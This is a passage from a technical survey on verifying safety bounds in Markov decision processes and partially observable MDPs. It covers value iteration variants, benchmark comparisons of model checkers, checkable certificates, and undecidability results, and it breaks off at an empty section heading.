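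Computing the smallest probability of reaching a target requires a simpler change. Every end component outside the target gets the value 0, because a policy can stay there forever and never reach the target.

Expected costs add another difficulty because they have no fixed upper bound, whereas probabilities never exceed 1. Baier and colleagues obtain a starting bound by using the model's structure to limit how often a run can visit each state on average. According to Hartmanns and Kaminski, these bounds are very conservative in practice, so interval iteration needs many iterations to lower them.

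### Two faster ways to get an upper bound

Quatmann and Katoen's sound value iteration gets more information from each round. For every state it computes x, the probability of reaching Bad within k steps, and y, the probability that the run is still undecided after k steps. In a model without choices, take the undecided state with the largest value, v. A run from that state either reaches Bad within k steps or continues from an undecided state whose value is at most v. So v ≤ x + y v, which gives v ≤ x / (1 − y). The largest of these ratios over all undecided states is an upper bound on the value of every undecided state, and the smallest is a lower bound. In the state with two tiny exits, x is 10^-7 and 1 − y is 2 × 10^-7 after one round, so both bounds are exactly 1/2.

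When the model includes choices, the worst action may depend on the bound assumed for the rest of the run. The algorithm therefore records how far it can lower the bound before another action becomes the worst, and lowers it no further. In one of Quatmann and Katoen's examples, the true value is 0.5, but the ratios alone would give an upper bound of 0.29 in the second round. The safeguard keeps the bound at 0.75. On 130 test problems, sound value iteration was about 20% faster on average than interval iteration. It still requires the program to collapse end components first.

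Optimistic value iteration, by Hartmanns and Kaminski, computes a candidate upper bound and then checks it. It first runs ordinary value iteration with the old stopping rule and adds a small amount to the results. If applying the Bellman operator once raises none of the new values, the candidate is a proven upper bound. Otherwise, the algorithm continues iterating from below for a while and then tries a new candidate.

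In the corridor with waiting, eight rounds give c = 0.1760 and d = 0.0872. Adding 0.02 to each gives a guess of c = 0.1960 and d = 0.1072. Applying the operator raises c to 0.1965, so the guess fails. After two more rounds, the guess is c = 0.1992 and d = 0.1092. Applying the operator to this guess gives 0.1983 for going fast and 0.1992 for waiting, so c does not rise, and 0.0996 for blocking, so d does not rise either. This proves a limit of 0.2 without removing the wait action. The check works for any operator that preserves order, and *Certificates for Probabilistic Pushdown Automata via Optimistic Value Iteration* (2023) applies it to a class of models with infinitely many states.

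In later tests, Hartmanns and colleagues found several models with end components on which optimistic value iteration finished only after the components were collapsed. Hartmanns and Kaminski had presented not needing this step as an advantage of their method. The tests probably turned out this way because a guess can pass the check only if it gives all states in an end component the same value. If two values differed, some state could move towards one with a higher value, and the operator would raise the lower value. A component with one state, like the corridor, cannot cause this problem.

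### What the comparisons found

Hartmanns and colleagues compared the algorithms in Storm and in mcsta, the model checker of the Modest Toolset. They chose 80 problems on which at least one method took more than 5 seconds and at least one took less than 120. Each run was limited to 15 minutes, four processor cores and 16 GB of memory. They had known answers for 71 of the problems and counted a result as wrong if it differed from the known answer by more than 0.1%.

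| Method | Program | Solved | Wrong | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration, old stopping rule | Storm | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| Value iteration, old stopping rule | mcsta | 72 | 7 | 1 |
| Interval iteration | Storm | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Optimistic value iteration | Storm | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Linear programming (Gurobi) | Storm | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| Linear programming (HiGHS) | mcsta | 38 | 1 | 41 |
| Value iteration with exact fractions | Storm | 25 | 0 | 55 |
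| Linear programming with exact fractions (SoPlex) | Storm | 10 | 0 | 70 |

The old stopping rule was the fastest, but it gave wrong answers on 6% to 9% of the problems. The sound variants in Storm avoided those errors and solved slightly more problems within the time limit, so there is little reason to use the old rule in a safety analysis. No sound variant was consistently faster than the others, and the choice of program affected the times about as much as the choice of variant.

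Linear programming usually performed worse than the other methods, despite its polynomial-time guarantee. The table shows its results with default settings. Splitting the model into parts and solving them one after another improved its performance, as did starting from approximate values. Policy iteration in exact arithmetic solved 50 problems with the same splitting.

The choice of problems affects how the algorithms rank. The guide's first version, from 2023, included no models with non-trivial end components, and its authors now call their earlier conclusions about such models premature. The new results still support optimistic value iteration as a sensible default. On a separate set of 200 models from a system that monitors risk during operation, methods based on value iteration did clearly worse than policy iteration and linear programming, and the old stopping rule was often wrong.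 Hardware also affects the comparison. On more than ten problems, two algorithms could differ by 30% on one machine and hardly at all on another.

PRISM was not part of this comparison. The 2019 edition of a competition for such tools ran nine of them on 100 basic problems, and the 2020 edition used the same problems to compare precision as well as speed. The most recent edition, held in 2023 and reported by Andriushchenko and colleagues, moved on to harder kinds of model and requirement, so it has no new times for PRISM, Storm and mcsta on the basic problems. The organisers never ranked the tools, although they found that some specialised tools were much faster than the rest on particular tasks.

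### Rounding errors and verified programs

The bounds above assume exact arithmetic, but fast programs use floating-point numbers, which keep about 16 significant digits. If the two exits of the slow state had probability 10^-17 instead of 10^-7, the probability of staying would round to exactly 1, and the program would treat the state as one that a run never leaves.

Rounding and built-in tolerances also affect methods that are exact in theory. Hartmanns and colleagues built a family of models in which the best policy must move along a chain of n states, with a 1/2 chance of falling back to the start at each step. A second action jumps straight to the end and looks better at first. The largest probability of success is 2/3, but for large n, policy iteration and all the floating-point linear programming solvers returned about 1/2, as did value iteration with the old stopping rule. The sound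 variants of value iteration gave correct results but took too long as n grew. Gurobi failed beyond n = 18 and HiGHS beyond n = 22, a difference due entirely to their default tolerances of 10^-6 and 10^-7, respectively. With a tolerance of 10^-9, both were correct up to n = 28. For any tolerance, there is an n large enough to produce a wrong result, so no setting is safe for all models.

Exact fractions remove the problem but are slower, as the table shows. Directed rounding is faster than exact fractions. The processor rounds every result down when calculating the lower bound and up when calculating the upper bound. The interval may then stop shrinking, but it always contains the true value.

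The remaining source of error is the program itself. Kohlen and colleagues note that the published pseudocode of sound value iteration has a small omission that causes trouble on only one of 78 benchmark models. They also report that mcsta's interval iteration for expected rewards never finishes on some inputs. In response, they wrote a version of interval iteration for probabilities and proved it correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The proof covers the mathematics, the directed rounding and the low-level code that a compiler turns into machine instructions. It guarantees that the two results are valid bounds whenever the program stops. It does not guarantee that the floating-point bounds come close together, but they always did in the tests.

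Those tests used 49 problems with between a million and a hundred million states. The verified code reached a gap of 10^-6 on all of them within the ten-minute limit. It was about as fast as the unverified versions and used about 20% more memory than mcsta's standard version. Earlier verified programs for MDPs used exact arithmetic and were too slow to compete.

The guarantee covers only the computation after mcsta has read the model, collapsed its end components and converted its probabilities to floating-point numbers. The code for these earlier steps is not verified. In the comparison by Hartmanns and colleagues, mcsta's interval iteration gave 12 wrong results, which they attribute at least partly to bugs in the code that collapses end components. Kohlen and colleagues plan to verify that step next.

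## Certificates that prove a bound and can be checked separately

A user who gets the answer "at most 0.2" from a model checker has to trust the program that produced it. Chatterjee and colleagues list four ways the answer can be wrong. The program may contain bugs, such as those suspected in mcsta's code for collapsing end components. It may use an unsound algorithm, as PRISM and Storm did with the old stopping rule. Floating-point rounding may push a value across the threshold. The program may also rely on outside software, such as a commercial linear programming solver, that makes its own errors.

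One remedy is to prove the program correct, as Kohlen and colleagues did for interval iteration, but this takes a lot of work and covers only one implementation of one algorithm. A certifying algorithm instead returns each answer with a certificate, which is data that a short, independent program can use to confirm the answer. Only that program needs to be trustworthy, since a bug in the model checker can at worst produce a certificate that the program rejects. Competitions for SAT solvers (programs that solve logic puzzles with yes-or-no variables) and for software verifiers already use formally verified checkers of this kind.

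### One Bellman step proves an upper bound

A certificate for an upper bound on the probability of harm is a vector x with one number between 0 and 1 for each state. The checker applies the Bellman operator B to x once. If no entry increases, meaning B(x) ≤ x, then for every state s, x(s) is an upper bound on the maximum probability of reaching Bad from s.

In the corridor example, the vector x = (0.2, 0.1) assigns 0.2 to the corridor and 0.1 to the doorway. The crash state's entry is fixed at 1 and the goal's at 0.

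| State | Action | Value after one step | Entry in x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | fast | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 | 0.2 |
| Corridor | slow | 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.118 | 0.2 |
| Corridor | wait | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Doorway | clear | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Doorway | blocked | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.1 |

No action gives a value above the entry for its state, so the crash probability from the corridor is at most 0.2 under every policy. The checker can verify this bound without computing the worst policy or the exact maximum probability, 2/11.

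The earlier argument for this rule used value iteration from below. The Knaster–Tarski theorem gives the rule without iteration. It applies because B preserves order and the vectors with entries between 0 and 1, compared entry by entry, form a complete lattice, meaning that every set of them has a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound.

Let D be the set of all vectors that pass the check, and let m be its greatest lower bound.

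1. For every x in D, m ≤ x, and therefore B(m) ≤ B(x) ≤ x.
2. So B(m) is also a lower bound of D. Since m is the greatest one, B(m) ≤ m.
3. Applying B to both sides gives B(B(m)) ≤ B(m), which puts B(m) itself in D. Hence m ≤ B(m).
4. Together, B(m) = m. Every other solution of the Bellman equations also belongs to D and so is at least m, which makes m the least solution.

The least solution is the true worst-case probability, and every vector that passes the check is an upper bound on it. Chatterjee and colleagues call this step fixed point induction and also use it for distances and costs.

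The true values pass the check, so every correct limit on harm has a certificate. But not every upper bound on the true values is a certificate, because raising one entry can make the check fail at another. The vector (0.2, 0.15) is above the true values in both entries, but it fails because going fast gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.235, which exceeds 0.2.

### Why lower bounds need a ranking function

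The reversed inequality, which requires that one step lower no entry of x, does not prove that x is a lower bound. For example, the vector (1, 0.5) solves the corridor's equations exactly, so one step lowers nothing, but as a lower bound it would wrongly imply that some policy makes a crash certain. The dual of the Knaster–Tarski theorem shows only that x is at or below the greatest solution of the equations, and the crash probability is the least solution.

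The wait action preserves the false value of 1 in the corridor without ever bringing the robot closer to a crash. A valid certificate must therefore also show progress toward a crash, using a ranking function r that gives each state a whole number or ∞. An action is value-preserving if the average of x over its next states is at least the current state's entry. For states outside Bad, every state with a positive entry in x must have a finite rank, and every state with a finite rank must have a value-preserving action that can lead to a state of lower rank.

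With x = (1, 0.5), the only value-preserving action in the corridor is to wait, which leads back to the corridor. The corridor's rank would then have to be at least 1 more than itself, which is impossible for a finite number, so the rank is ∞ and the checker rejects the certificate. The vector (0.18, 0.09) passes. Going fast gives 0.181 and a blocked doorway gives 0.09, so both are value-preserving. The ranks are 0 for the crash, 1 for the corridor and 2 for the doorway. The certificate therefore proves that some policy crashes with probability at least 0.18, which refutes a threshold of 0.15.

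The two conditions suffice because they guarantee a policy that reaches Bad from s with probability at least x(s). This policy always picks the value-preserving action with the lowest-ranked next state, so the average of x along its runs never falls. In a finite model, a run eventually enters Bad or gets trapped among states from which this policy cannot reach Bad, with probability 1. The trapped states have rank ∞, so x is 0 there. The average of x therefore starts at x(s) and ends no higher than the probability of reaching Bad.

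A lower bound on the probability of success must hold whatever actions the robot takes, so it needs a stricter ranking function, in which every action has a possible next state of lower rank. Subtracting the safety certificate from 1 gives (0.8, 0.9) as a candidate lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal. Neither value falls after one step: the smallest results are 0.8 in the corridor, from waiting, and 0.9 at the doorway, from a blockage. But a robot that always waits succeeds with probability 0. Waiting breaks the ranking rule because it leaves the robot in the corridor, at the same rank. Without the wait action, the ranks 0 for the goal, 1 for the doorway and 2 for the corridor satisfy the rule, and the certificate proves a success probability of at least 0.8.

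### Certifying the cost floor

From the corridor, the smallest expected cost of reaching the crash or the goal is 2.9. The certificate is the vector (2.9, 1), with entries for the corridor and the doorway, and 0 for the crash and the goal. The check adds the cost of each action to the probability-weighted average of the entries for the next states. In the corridor, this gives 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9 for going fast, 4.98 for going slow and 3.9 for waiting. At the doorway, it gives 1 if the passage is clear and 3 + 0.5 × 2.9 = 4.45 if it is blocked. None of these values is below the entry for its state, so the lower bounds hold.

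This time the inequality suffices without a ranking function, even though this is a lower bound, because a run that never finishes has infinite cost by convention. A policy with a positive probability of never finishing therefore has infinite expected cost, which satisfies any lower bound. Under every other policy, the cost so far plus the entry for the current state never falls on average. This sum starts at 2.9 and equals the total cost once the run has ended, so the expected cost is at least 2.9.

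The proof requires that costs are non-negative, endless runs have infinite cost, and every entry of the vector is finite. The last condition excludes ∞ as a spurious solution. For example, for a fast robot that always meets a blockage, the equation e = 2 + 0.9 × (3 + 0.5 × e) has the solution 94/11, but ∞ also solves it. A certificate that claims an infinite cost therefore needs a ranking function to show that runs have a positive probability of never finishing.

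If waiting had cost 0, the same vector would pass the check, because waiting would give 0 + 2.9. However, the lower bound would hold only under the infinite convention. For the accumulating convention, Chatterjee and colleagues design a longer certificate that includes a set of states the checker treats as finished, with value 0. A second ranking function proves that this set includes every state from which a policy can avoid all further cost. If waiting had cost 0, the corridor would belong to this set, and its entry in the vector would have to drop to 0.

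The next table gives the certificate for each of the four kinds of threshold, with endless runs counted as infinite cost.

| Requirement | What one Bellman step must do | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on harm | raise no entry, taking the largest probability | none |
| Minimum chance of success | lower no entry, taking the smallest probability | finite rank under all actions wherever the entry is positive |
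| Budget | raise no entry, taking the largest cost | finite rank under all actions wherever the entry is finite |
| Floor | lower no entry, taking the smallest cost | none if all entries are finite |

### A verified checker and a certified benchmark set

Chatterjee and colleagues give certificates for upper and lower bounds on the largest and smallest probabilities and expected rewards. The certificates work for every finite MDP, including those with end components. Earlier proposals covered less; one had a formally verified theory but handled only upper bounds on the largest probability and lower bounds on the smallest.

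The group proved in Isabelle/HOL that a valid certificate implies its bound. In doing so, they found a gap in their own written proof for lower bounds on expected rewards. The argument worked for the smallest reward, but it relied on an inequality that can fail for the largest, because the policy with the best real reward need not be the best one for the numbers in x. They repaired the proof by showing that the statement holds for every policy. They then used the Isabelle development to generate a checker that computes with exact fractions.

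The unverified model checker, here a modified version of Storm, finds the certificate. Policy iteration in exact arithmetic produces one with almost no extra work, since the exact values satisfy both inequalities. Interval iteration is harder to adapt, because a rounding error in the last digit can violate an inequality. In the corridor example, rounding 2/11 and 1/11 to four places gives (0.1818, 0.0909). This vector fails the check for an upper bound because going fast gives 0.18181, which exceeds 0.1818. Rounding both numbers up gives (0.1819, 0.0910), which passes.

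Storm can do the same with directed rounding. A second technique, smoothing, moves each value only part of the way towards its new value:

new x = γ × x + (1 − γ) × B(x).

Smoothing slows convergence but leaves some slack in the inequalities. A vector passes the smoothed check exactly when it passes the original one. Plain interval iteration produced many invalid certificates in the tests. The best variant combined directed rounding with light smoothing (γ = 0.05).

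The tests used 366 problems from the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, a public collection of models, and 71 further models with non-trivial end components, which the collection lacks. Each run had four processor cores, 16 GB of memory and 15 minutes, and the two bounds had to agree to within a relative difference of 10^-6 in every state. Exact policy iteration or the best variant of interval iteration solved and certified 396 problems. Chatterjee and colleagues give the total number of problems as 447, although the two groups add up to 437; about nine in ten were certified on either count. These certificates gave the collection its first formally certified reference results. Each method solved many problems that the other could not.

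Producing a certificate usually took up to twice as long as plain exact policy iteration, and 1.5 to 4 times as long as plain interval iteration. Models with up to 100,000 states usually needed less than a minute, and models with more than ten million usually ran out of time. Also running the verified checker roughly doubled the total time for exact policy iteration and caused some more runs to exceed the limits. The checker finished within a few seconds on models with up to about 100,000 states, and usually within 30 seconds on models with up to a million, with much of that time spent reading the files.

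The verified interval iteration by Kohlen and colleagues handled larger models, with up to a hundred million states, so certificates are not yet the better choice at that scale. Their advantage is that the user has to trust less. The checker compares the vector with the MDP's exact probabilities, so it would expose an error in collapsing end components or in converting fractions to floating-point numbers. Checking also helped the group find bugs in their own additions to Storm. The steps that build the MDP from its description, export it and read it back in remain unverified, so if Storm misread the description, the certificate would prove a bound for the wrong model.

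### Farkas certificates and witnessing subsystems

Funke, Jantsch and Baier introduced another family of certificates, based on linear programming, in *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* (2019). By Farkas' lemma, on which these certificates rest, for any matrix A and vector b, either some x ≥ 0 satisfies Ax ≤ b, or some y ≥ 0 satisfies Aᵀy ≥ 0 and bᵀy < 0, but not both.

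For a limit λ on harm, a solution to one system is a value vector that passes the Bellman check and has an entry of at most λ for the start state. A solution to the other is a vector y with one number for each action in each state, representing the expected number of times a policy takes that action. Departures from a state cannot exceed arrivals, and the resulting probability of harm must be above λ. Such a vector shows that some policy violates the limit. In the corridor, only the first system has a solution for a limit of 0.2, and only the second has one for 0.15.

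An example of the second kind assigns 1.8 to going fast, 1.6 to a blocked doorway and 0 to every other action. The corridor has 1 arrival from the start and 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 from the doorway, which covers its 1.8 departures. The doorway has 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 arrivals, which covers its 1.6 departures. The crash probability is therefore at least 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18. This is the same lower bound as before, obtained from visit counts instead of a ranking function.

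A policy that violates the bound could also serve as evidence. Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz (2024) point out in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* that checking such a policy requires computing its probability of harm in the induced Markov chain, while checking a certificate only requires verifying that the inequalities hold. They extend Farkas certificates to several requirements at once, such as reaching a goal with probability at least 0.9 while encountering an error with probability at most 0.2.

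This approach is weakest on models with end components. The original Farkas certificates assume that the model has none. The extension collapses them first, so a complete proof must also certify that the program found them correctly. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) provides such a certificate with an implementation, and also covers temporal requirements, such as that the system serves every request. For a single bound on a probability, the fixed point certificates are more concise because they need at most one ranking function.

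Farkas certificates can also explain a violation through a witnessing subsystem, a part of the model that exceeds the threshold even when every transition out of it leads to a harmless dead end. Adding the rest of the model cannot lower the largest probability of harm, so the full model exceeds the threshold too. The corridor without its doorway has a crash probability of 0.1, which is enough to refute a limit of 0.05 but not one of 0.15. In a model with thousands of states, a small subsystem helps an engineer locate the problem. Earlier methods listed violating paths, and the lists were often huge. The 2025 work finds the smallest subsystems with mixed-integer programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Checking a subsystem takes more computation than checking a vector state by state, so subsystems are better suited to debugging than to routine certification.

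### Limits on several kinds of failure at once

If each kind of failure has its own limit, a verifier can treat the limits one at a time, because every policy must meet all of them. Some requirements tie the failures together, and separate limits then lose information. Bao and colleagues give a small example with two failure states. Under one action, the two failures have probabilities 0.005 and 0.005. Under the other, they have 0.009 and 0.001. Otherwise the run ends well. Suppose that the system runs twice, independently but with the same choices, and that the probability of ending in the same failure both times must be at most θ. With p₁ and p₂ for the two failure probabilities, the requirement is

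p₁² + p₂² ≤ θ.

The first action gives 0.00005 and the second 0.000082. Choosing between them at random is never worse than the second, so the true worst case is 0.000082. Bounding p₁ and p₂ separately shows only that p₁ is at most 0.009 and p₂ is at most 0.005. Those bounds allow a total of 0.000106, so they cannot prove even a limit of 0.0001.

Watanabe and Unno (2026) proposed a procedure for such requirements. The permitted pairs (p₁, p₂), or longer lists if there are more failures, form the safe region. This region must be convex, and lowering a failure probability must never make a safe combination unsafe. The procedure keeps an outer approximation, a set that contains every combination some policy can produce. Each query bounds one weighted sum of the failure probabilities, which confines the outer approximation to a half-space (one side of a straight line or, in higher dimensions,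 of a flat surface). Because the safe region is convex, the proof is complete once that region contains every corner of the outer approximation.

In the example, equal weights give p₁ + p₂ ≤ 0.01. The worst corners of the remaining triangle are (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01), where the sum of squares is 0.0001, so a single query proves the limit of 0.0001. For a limit of 0.00009, these corners lie outside the safe region. Two more queries add p₁ ≤ 0.009 and p₂ ≤ 0.005. The largest sum of squares is now 0.000082, at the corner (0.009, 0.001), so the proof succeeds. A limit of 0.00008 is false because the policy that always takes the second action exceeds it.

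Every half-space can have a certificate of the usual kind, whose entries for the failure states are the weights. The list of vectors and the test of the corners together form a certificate for the joint requirement.

The number of queries depends on the choice of weights. Watanabe and Unno take the corner farthest from the safe region in Euclidean distance and weight the failures according to the direction from the nearest safe point to that corner. Bao and colleagues generalise this rule by letting the user choose how to measure the violation. One of their new rules measures the largest excess in any single failure probability. Another, the gauge rule, measures the factor by which the safe region would have to grow to contain the outer approximation. The gauge rule applies only if the requirement does not force any failure probability to be exactly 0.

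They compared the rules on 24 problems drawn from grid worlds, robot missions and network routing. The models had between 4 and 10 kinds of failure, half of the problems were safe, and each run could make at most 50 queries. The baselines were two other methods that map out the achievable combinations without regard to the safe region.

| Rule for choosing weights | Safe problems decided (of 12) | Queries | Seconds | Unsafe problems decided (of 12) | Queries | Seconds |
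|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distance (Watanabe and Unno) | 10 | 247 | 3,317 | 12 | 58 | 89 |
| Largest single excess | 9 | 284 | 894 | 12 | 58 | 63 |
| Gauge | 12 | 78 | 105 | 12 | 24 | 35 |
| Baseline 1 | 5 | 441 | 4,881 | 9 | 209 | 1,950 |
| Baseline 2 | 9 | 312 | 4,161 | 9 | 190 | 1,896 |

The gauge rule was the only one to decide every problem, and it needed the fewest queries. It was also faster, partly because it chose weights more quickly. With the ordinary distance, the program took 3,317 seconds on the safe problems and spent 3,045 of them choosing weights, because each choice required a numerical search for the nearest safe point. A faster solver would narrow that gap but would not reduce the number of queries. The evidence is still preliminary. Bao and colleagues built their own models because no benchmark set existed for this kind of requirement, and all the safe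 regions came from one family of quadratic formulas. Two of the undecided runs stopped because of numerical failures in the geometry, before reaching the query limit.

### Models with infinitely many states

Watanabe and Unno designed their procedure for probabilistic programs, whose variables can take infinitely many values. A vector can't list an entry for every state of such a program, but a formula can replace it. Suppose that a robot stands n steps from a ledge. At each step, the environment chooses whether the robot moves one step away with probability 2/3 and one step closer with probability 1/3, or does so with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4. Let x(n) = 2^(−n), which equals 1 at the ledge. One Bellman step multiplies x(n) by 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2 = 1 under the first choice and by 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 2 = 0.875 under the second. Neither choice increases the expected value of x, so a robot that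 starts ten steps away falls with probability at most x(10) = 1/1024.

A supermartingale is a quantity whose average never rises from one step to the next, and a formula that uses one to prove a bound is a supermartingale certificate. The certificate can be checked with algebra, without going through the states. Finding a suitable formula is the hard part, and a search may fail even when the bound is true. According to Baier and colleagues, some published certificates of this kind are sound but incomplete, while others are also complete for finite systems.

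Lower bounds become even harder. Let x(n) = 1 for every n. One step leaves these values unchanged, and the distance to the ledge is a finite rank for every state, so the certificate would pass the test for finite models and wrongly prove that a fall is certain. The argument for finite models fails here because the robot can drift away forever through states that all have a positive entry, without getting trapped anywhere. Infinitely many choices raise further questions of soundness. *Countable Nondeterminism in Weighted Programming* (2026) studies when this style of reasoning stays valid for programs with such choices, and proves its results in the proof checker Lean.

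## Adversaries that cannot see the whole state

A certificate for an MDP covers every policy, including policies that use information no real attacker has. For example, suppose a lock has a random four-digit code and shuts for good after three wrong tries. The state has to include the code, because the code determines which guess opens the lock. A policy can depend on the state, so one policy enters the right code, and the worst-case probability of a break-in is 1. A better algorithm can't lower this figure, because it is exact for the model. An attacker who cannot see the code can do no better than try three different codes, which succeeds with probability 3/10,000.

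Bork and colleagues make the same point with the game Mastermind, which is trivial for a player who knows the secret code. In their tests on the Crypt benchmark, the largest probability of reaching the target is 1 for policies that see the state and 0.33 for policies that see only observations. On Nrp, the figures are 1 and 0.12. Seeing the state makes little difference in a third benchmark, where a drone must avoid a moving obstacle that it can see only at close range. The probability is 0.98 with full sight and between 0.96 and 0.97 without it.

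A bound computed for an adversary that sees the whole state still holds for one that sees less, because it also covers every policy that uses less information. A bound for the restricted adversary is tighter, but it also assumes that the model includes everything the adversary can observe. For example, if the lock's code has four different digits and the adversary can see which four keys are worn, only 24 codes remain, and three tries succeed with probability 1/8.

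### Observations and beliefs

A partially observable MDP (POMDP) is an MDP with a finite set of observations and a function O that assigns an observation O(s) to each state s. In the lock example, the observation shows whether the lock is open and how many tries are left, but not the code. States with the same observation must have the same available actions, since otherwise the list of actions would reveal part of the state.

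Replacing every state in a path by its observation gives the path's trace, an alternating sequence of observations and actions. A policy is observation-based if it makes the same choice, or randomises in the same way, after any two paths with the same trace. Such a policy may remember the whole trace, and whoever designs it may know the model in full. Only the states are hidden. The safety question is now whether

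Pr^σ(reach Bad) ≤ λ for every observation-based policy σ.

Some authors attach a random signal to each transition instead of an observation to each state. According to *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024), the two kinds of model are equivalent, although the version with state observations may need more states.

A belief b gives the probability b(s) of each state s, given the trace so far. After action a and observation z, Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′. For every state t with observation z,

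b′(t) = Σ_s b(s) × P(s, a, t) / Σ_u Σ_s b(s) × P(s, a, u),

where u ranges over all states with observation z. All other states get probability 0. The numerator is the probability of moving to t, and the denominator is the probability of observing z.

In the nine-state example by Bork and colleagues, action a leads from the start state s0 back to s0 with probability 1/5, to s1 with probability 3/5 and to s2 with probability 1/5. The states s1 and s2 produce the same observation, which therefore has probability 4/5. After this observation, the belief is 3/4 for s1 and 1/4 for s2. Taking a again leads to s3 with certainty from s1 and with probability 3/4 from s2, so the probability of moving to s3 under this belief is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 3/4 = 15/16.

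In the lock example, the initial belief gives each code a probability of 1/10,000. A wrong guess rules out one code and raises the probability of each remaining code to 1/9,999. Before any guess is made, the probability that the second guess will open the lock is therefore 9,999/10,000 × 1/9,999 = 1/10,000, and the probability for the third is the same.

### An MDP whose states are beliefs

The belief MDP treats each belief as a state. If action a in belief b produces observation z, the next state is the belief updated on a and z, and the probability of this transition is the probability of observing z. The belief MDP is fully observable because anyone who knows the trace can calculate the belief. The maximum probability of reaching Bad in the belief MDP equals the maximum over all observation-based policies of the POMDP. If some bad states produce the same observations as harmless ones,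 the modeller can first add an observation that identifies Bad. This doesn't help an attacker, because the harm has already occurred.

The drawback is that there may be infinitely many beliefs. *Decisiveness for Countable MDPs and Insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a single action. After the first step, the hidden state may be q1, where the run stays forever, or q2, from which it can still reach the target. The observation is the same at every step until the run reaches the target. After n such observations, the probability of q2 is 2/(3ⁿ + 1), which gives 1/2, 1/5, 1/14 and so on. This probability keeps falling without reaching 0, so every step produces a new belief.

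When a POMDP has only finitely many reachable beliefs, the methods for finite MDPs apply directly. Bork and colleagues found that this happens quite often. A larger version of Crypt has about 70,000 states but only about 20,000 reachable beliefs, and Storm solved its belief MDP in 8.5 seconds. But a network model with about 20,000 states has about 30 million reachable beliefs, and Storm needed ten minutes for it.

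### How memory helps an adversary

Memoryless policies are enough to find the largest probability of reaching Bad in a finite MDP, but not when states are hidden. In the nine-state example, treating the first step differently raises the probability from about 0.58 to about 0.64, and some policy with more memory achieves 0.65. A policy that sees the full state reaches the target with probability 1 by taking action a in s6 and action b in s5. No observation-based policy can imitate it, because the two states look the same.

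Limiting the attacker's memory in the analysis can make the lock look safer than it is. Suppose the lock allows 5,000 tries and doesn't show how many are left. An attacker without memory who never randomises enters the same code every time and succeeds with probability 1/10,000. One who picks a random code each time succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9999^5000, about 0.39. An attacker who keeps a list of the codes already tried succeeds with probability 0.5. If the analysis covers only memoryless attackers, the lock therefore meets a limit of 0.4 on the probability of success, even though an attacker with memory can exceed it.

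Bork and colleagues warn against assuming that an adversary has little memory. A designer can legitimately limit the memory of their own controller, because the analysis then covers exactly the controller in use.

### Why no algorithm decides the threshold question

A POMDP with a single observation is a probabilistic automaton. The observer learns nothing during the run, so a deterministic policy is a fixed sequence of actions. Even in this case the threshold question is undecidable, meaning no algorithm answers it correctly for every model.

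The difficulty arises because a belief over a few states can store a string of any length. Suppose there are two hidden states, A and B, and let x be the probability of A. Under the action "one", A stays where it is and B moves to A with probability 1/2, so x becomes 1/2 + x/2. Under the action "zero", A moves to B with probability 1/2 and B stays where it is, so x becomes x/2. Each action inserts its digit directly after the point in the binary expansion of x. Starting from x = 0, the sequence one, zero, one gives 0.1, then 0.01, then 0.101, which is 5/8.

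A standard proof uses this storage to encode Post's correspondence problem, which no algorithm can solve in every case. The problem is to decide, given a list of pairs of words, whether some sequence of these pairs gives the same text when the first words are joined as when the second words are joined.

1. The automaton has one action for each pair. It stores the first text as a number x and the second as a number y, written so that different texts give different numbers.
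2. With probability 1/2 it runs the part that stores x, which ends in success with probability x. Otherwise it runs the part that stores y, which ends in success with probability 1 − y. The total is p = 1/2 + (x − y)/2, which equals 1/2 exactly when the texts agree.
3. Two independent copies run on the same actions, and the combined run reaches its target if the first copy succeeds and the second fails. This has probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4 and equals 1/4 only if p = 1/2.

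An algorithm that could decide whether some non-empty sequence of actions achieves a probability of 1/4 would therefore solve Post's problem. A limit on harm fails only if some policy exceeds it, and whether such a policy exists is also undecidable. *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues, 2014) starts from the known result that no algorithm can decide whether some sequence succeeds with probability greater than 1/2.

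### Finding violations and proving safety

If a limit on harm is false, a program can always discover this. Suppose that some policy reaches Bad with probability above λ. The probability that it reaches Bad within k steps approaches this value as k grows, so it already exceeds λ for some k. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, use this argument to show that policies with finite memory come arbitrarily close to the largest probability of reaching Bad in every POMDP.

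For each k there are finitely many deterministic plans, and the best of them does at least as well as any randomised plan. A program can go through k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, calculate the exact probability for every plan, and stop when one exceeds λ. The search is slow because there are so many plans. With two actions and two observations, a five-step plan must specify an action for 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 situations, so there are 2^31 plans, about two billion.

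If the limit is true, this program runs forever. A second program that eventually proved every true limit would solve the problem, because running both side by side would always produce an answer. Since the problem is undecidable, no such program exists.

In a finite MDP, every true limit on harm has a certificate. No certificate format can provide one for every true limit in all POMDPs. If such a format existed, a program could prove every true limit by generating every possible certificate in turn and checking each one, which the reasoning above rules out.

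Two special cases remain decidable. When the limit is 0, it is enough to search for a path to Bad, as in an ordinary MDP, because a policy that randomises over all actions follows every path with positive probability. A deadline also makes the problem decidable, because it leaves only finitely many plans to check, although it makes the problem harder for ordinary MDPs. Fijalkow and colleagues describe the corresponding problem for rewards over a fixed number of steps as PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

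### The largest probability cannot be approximated

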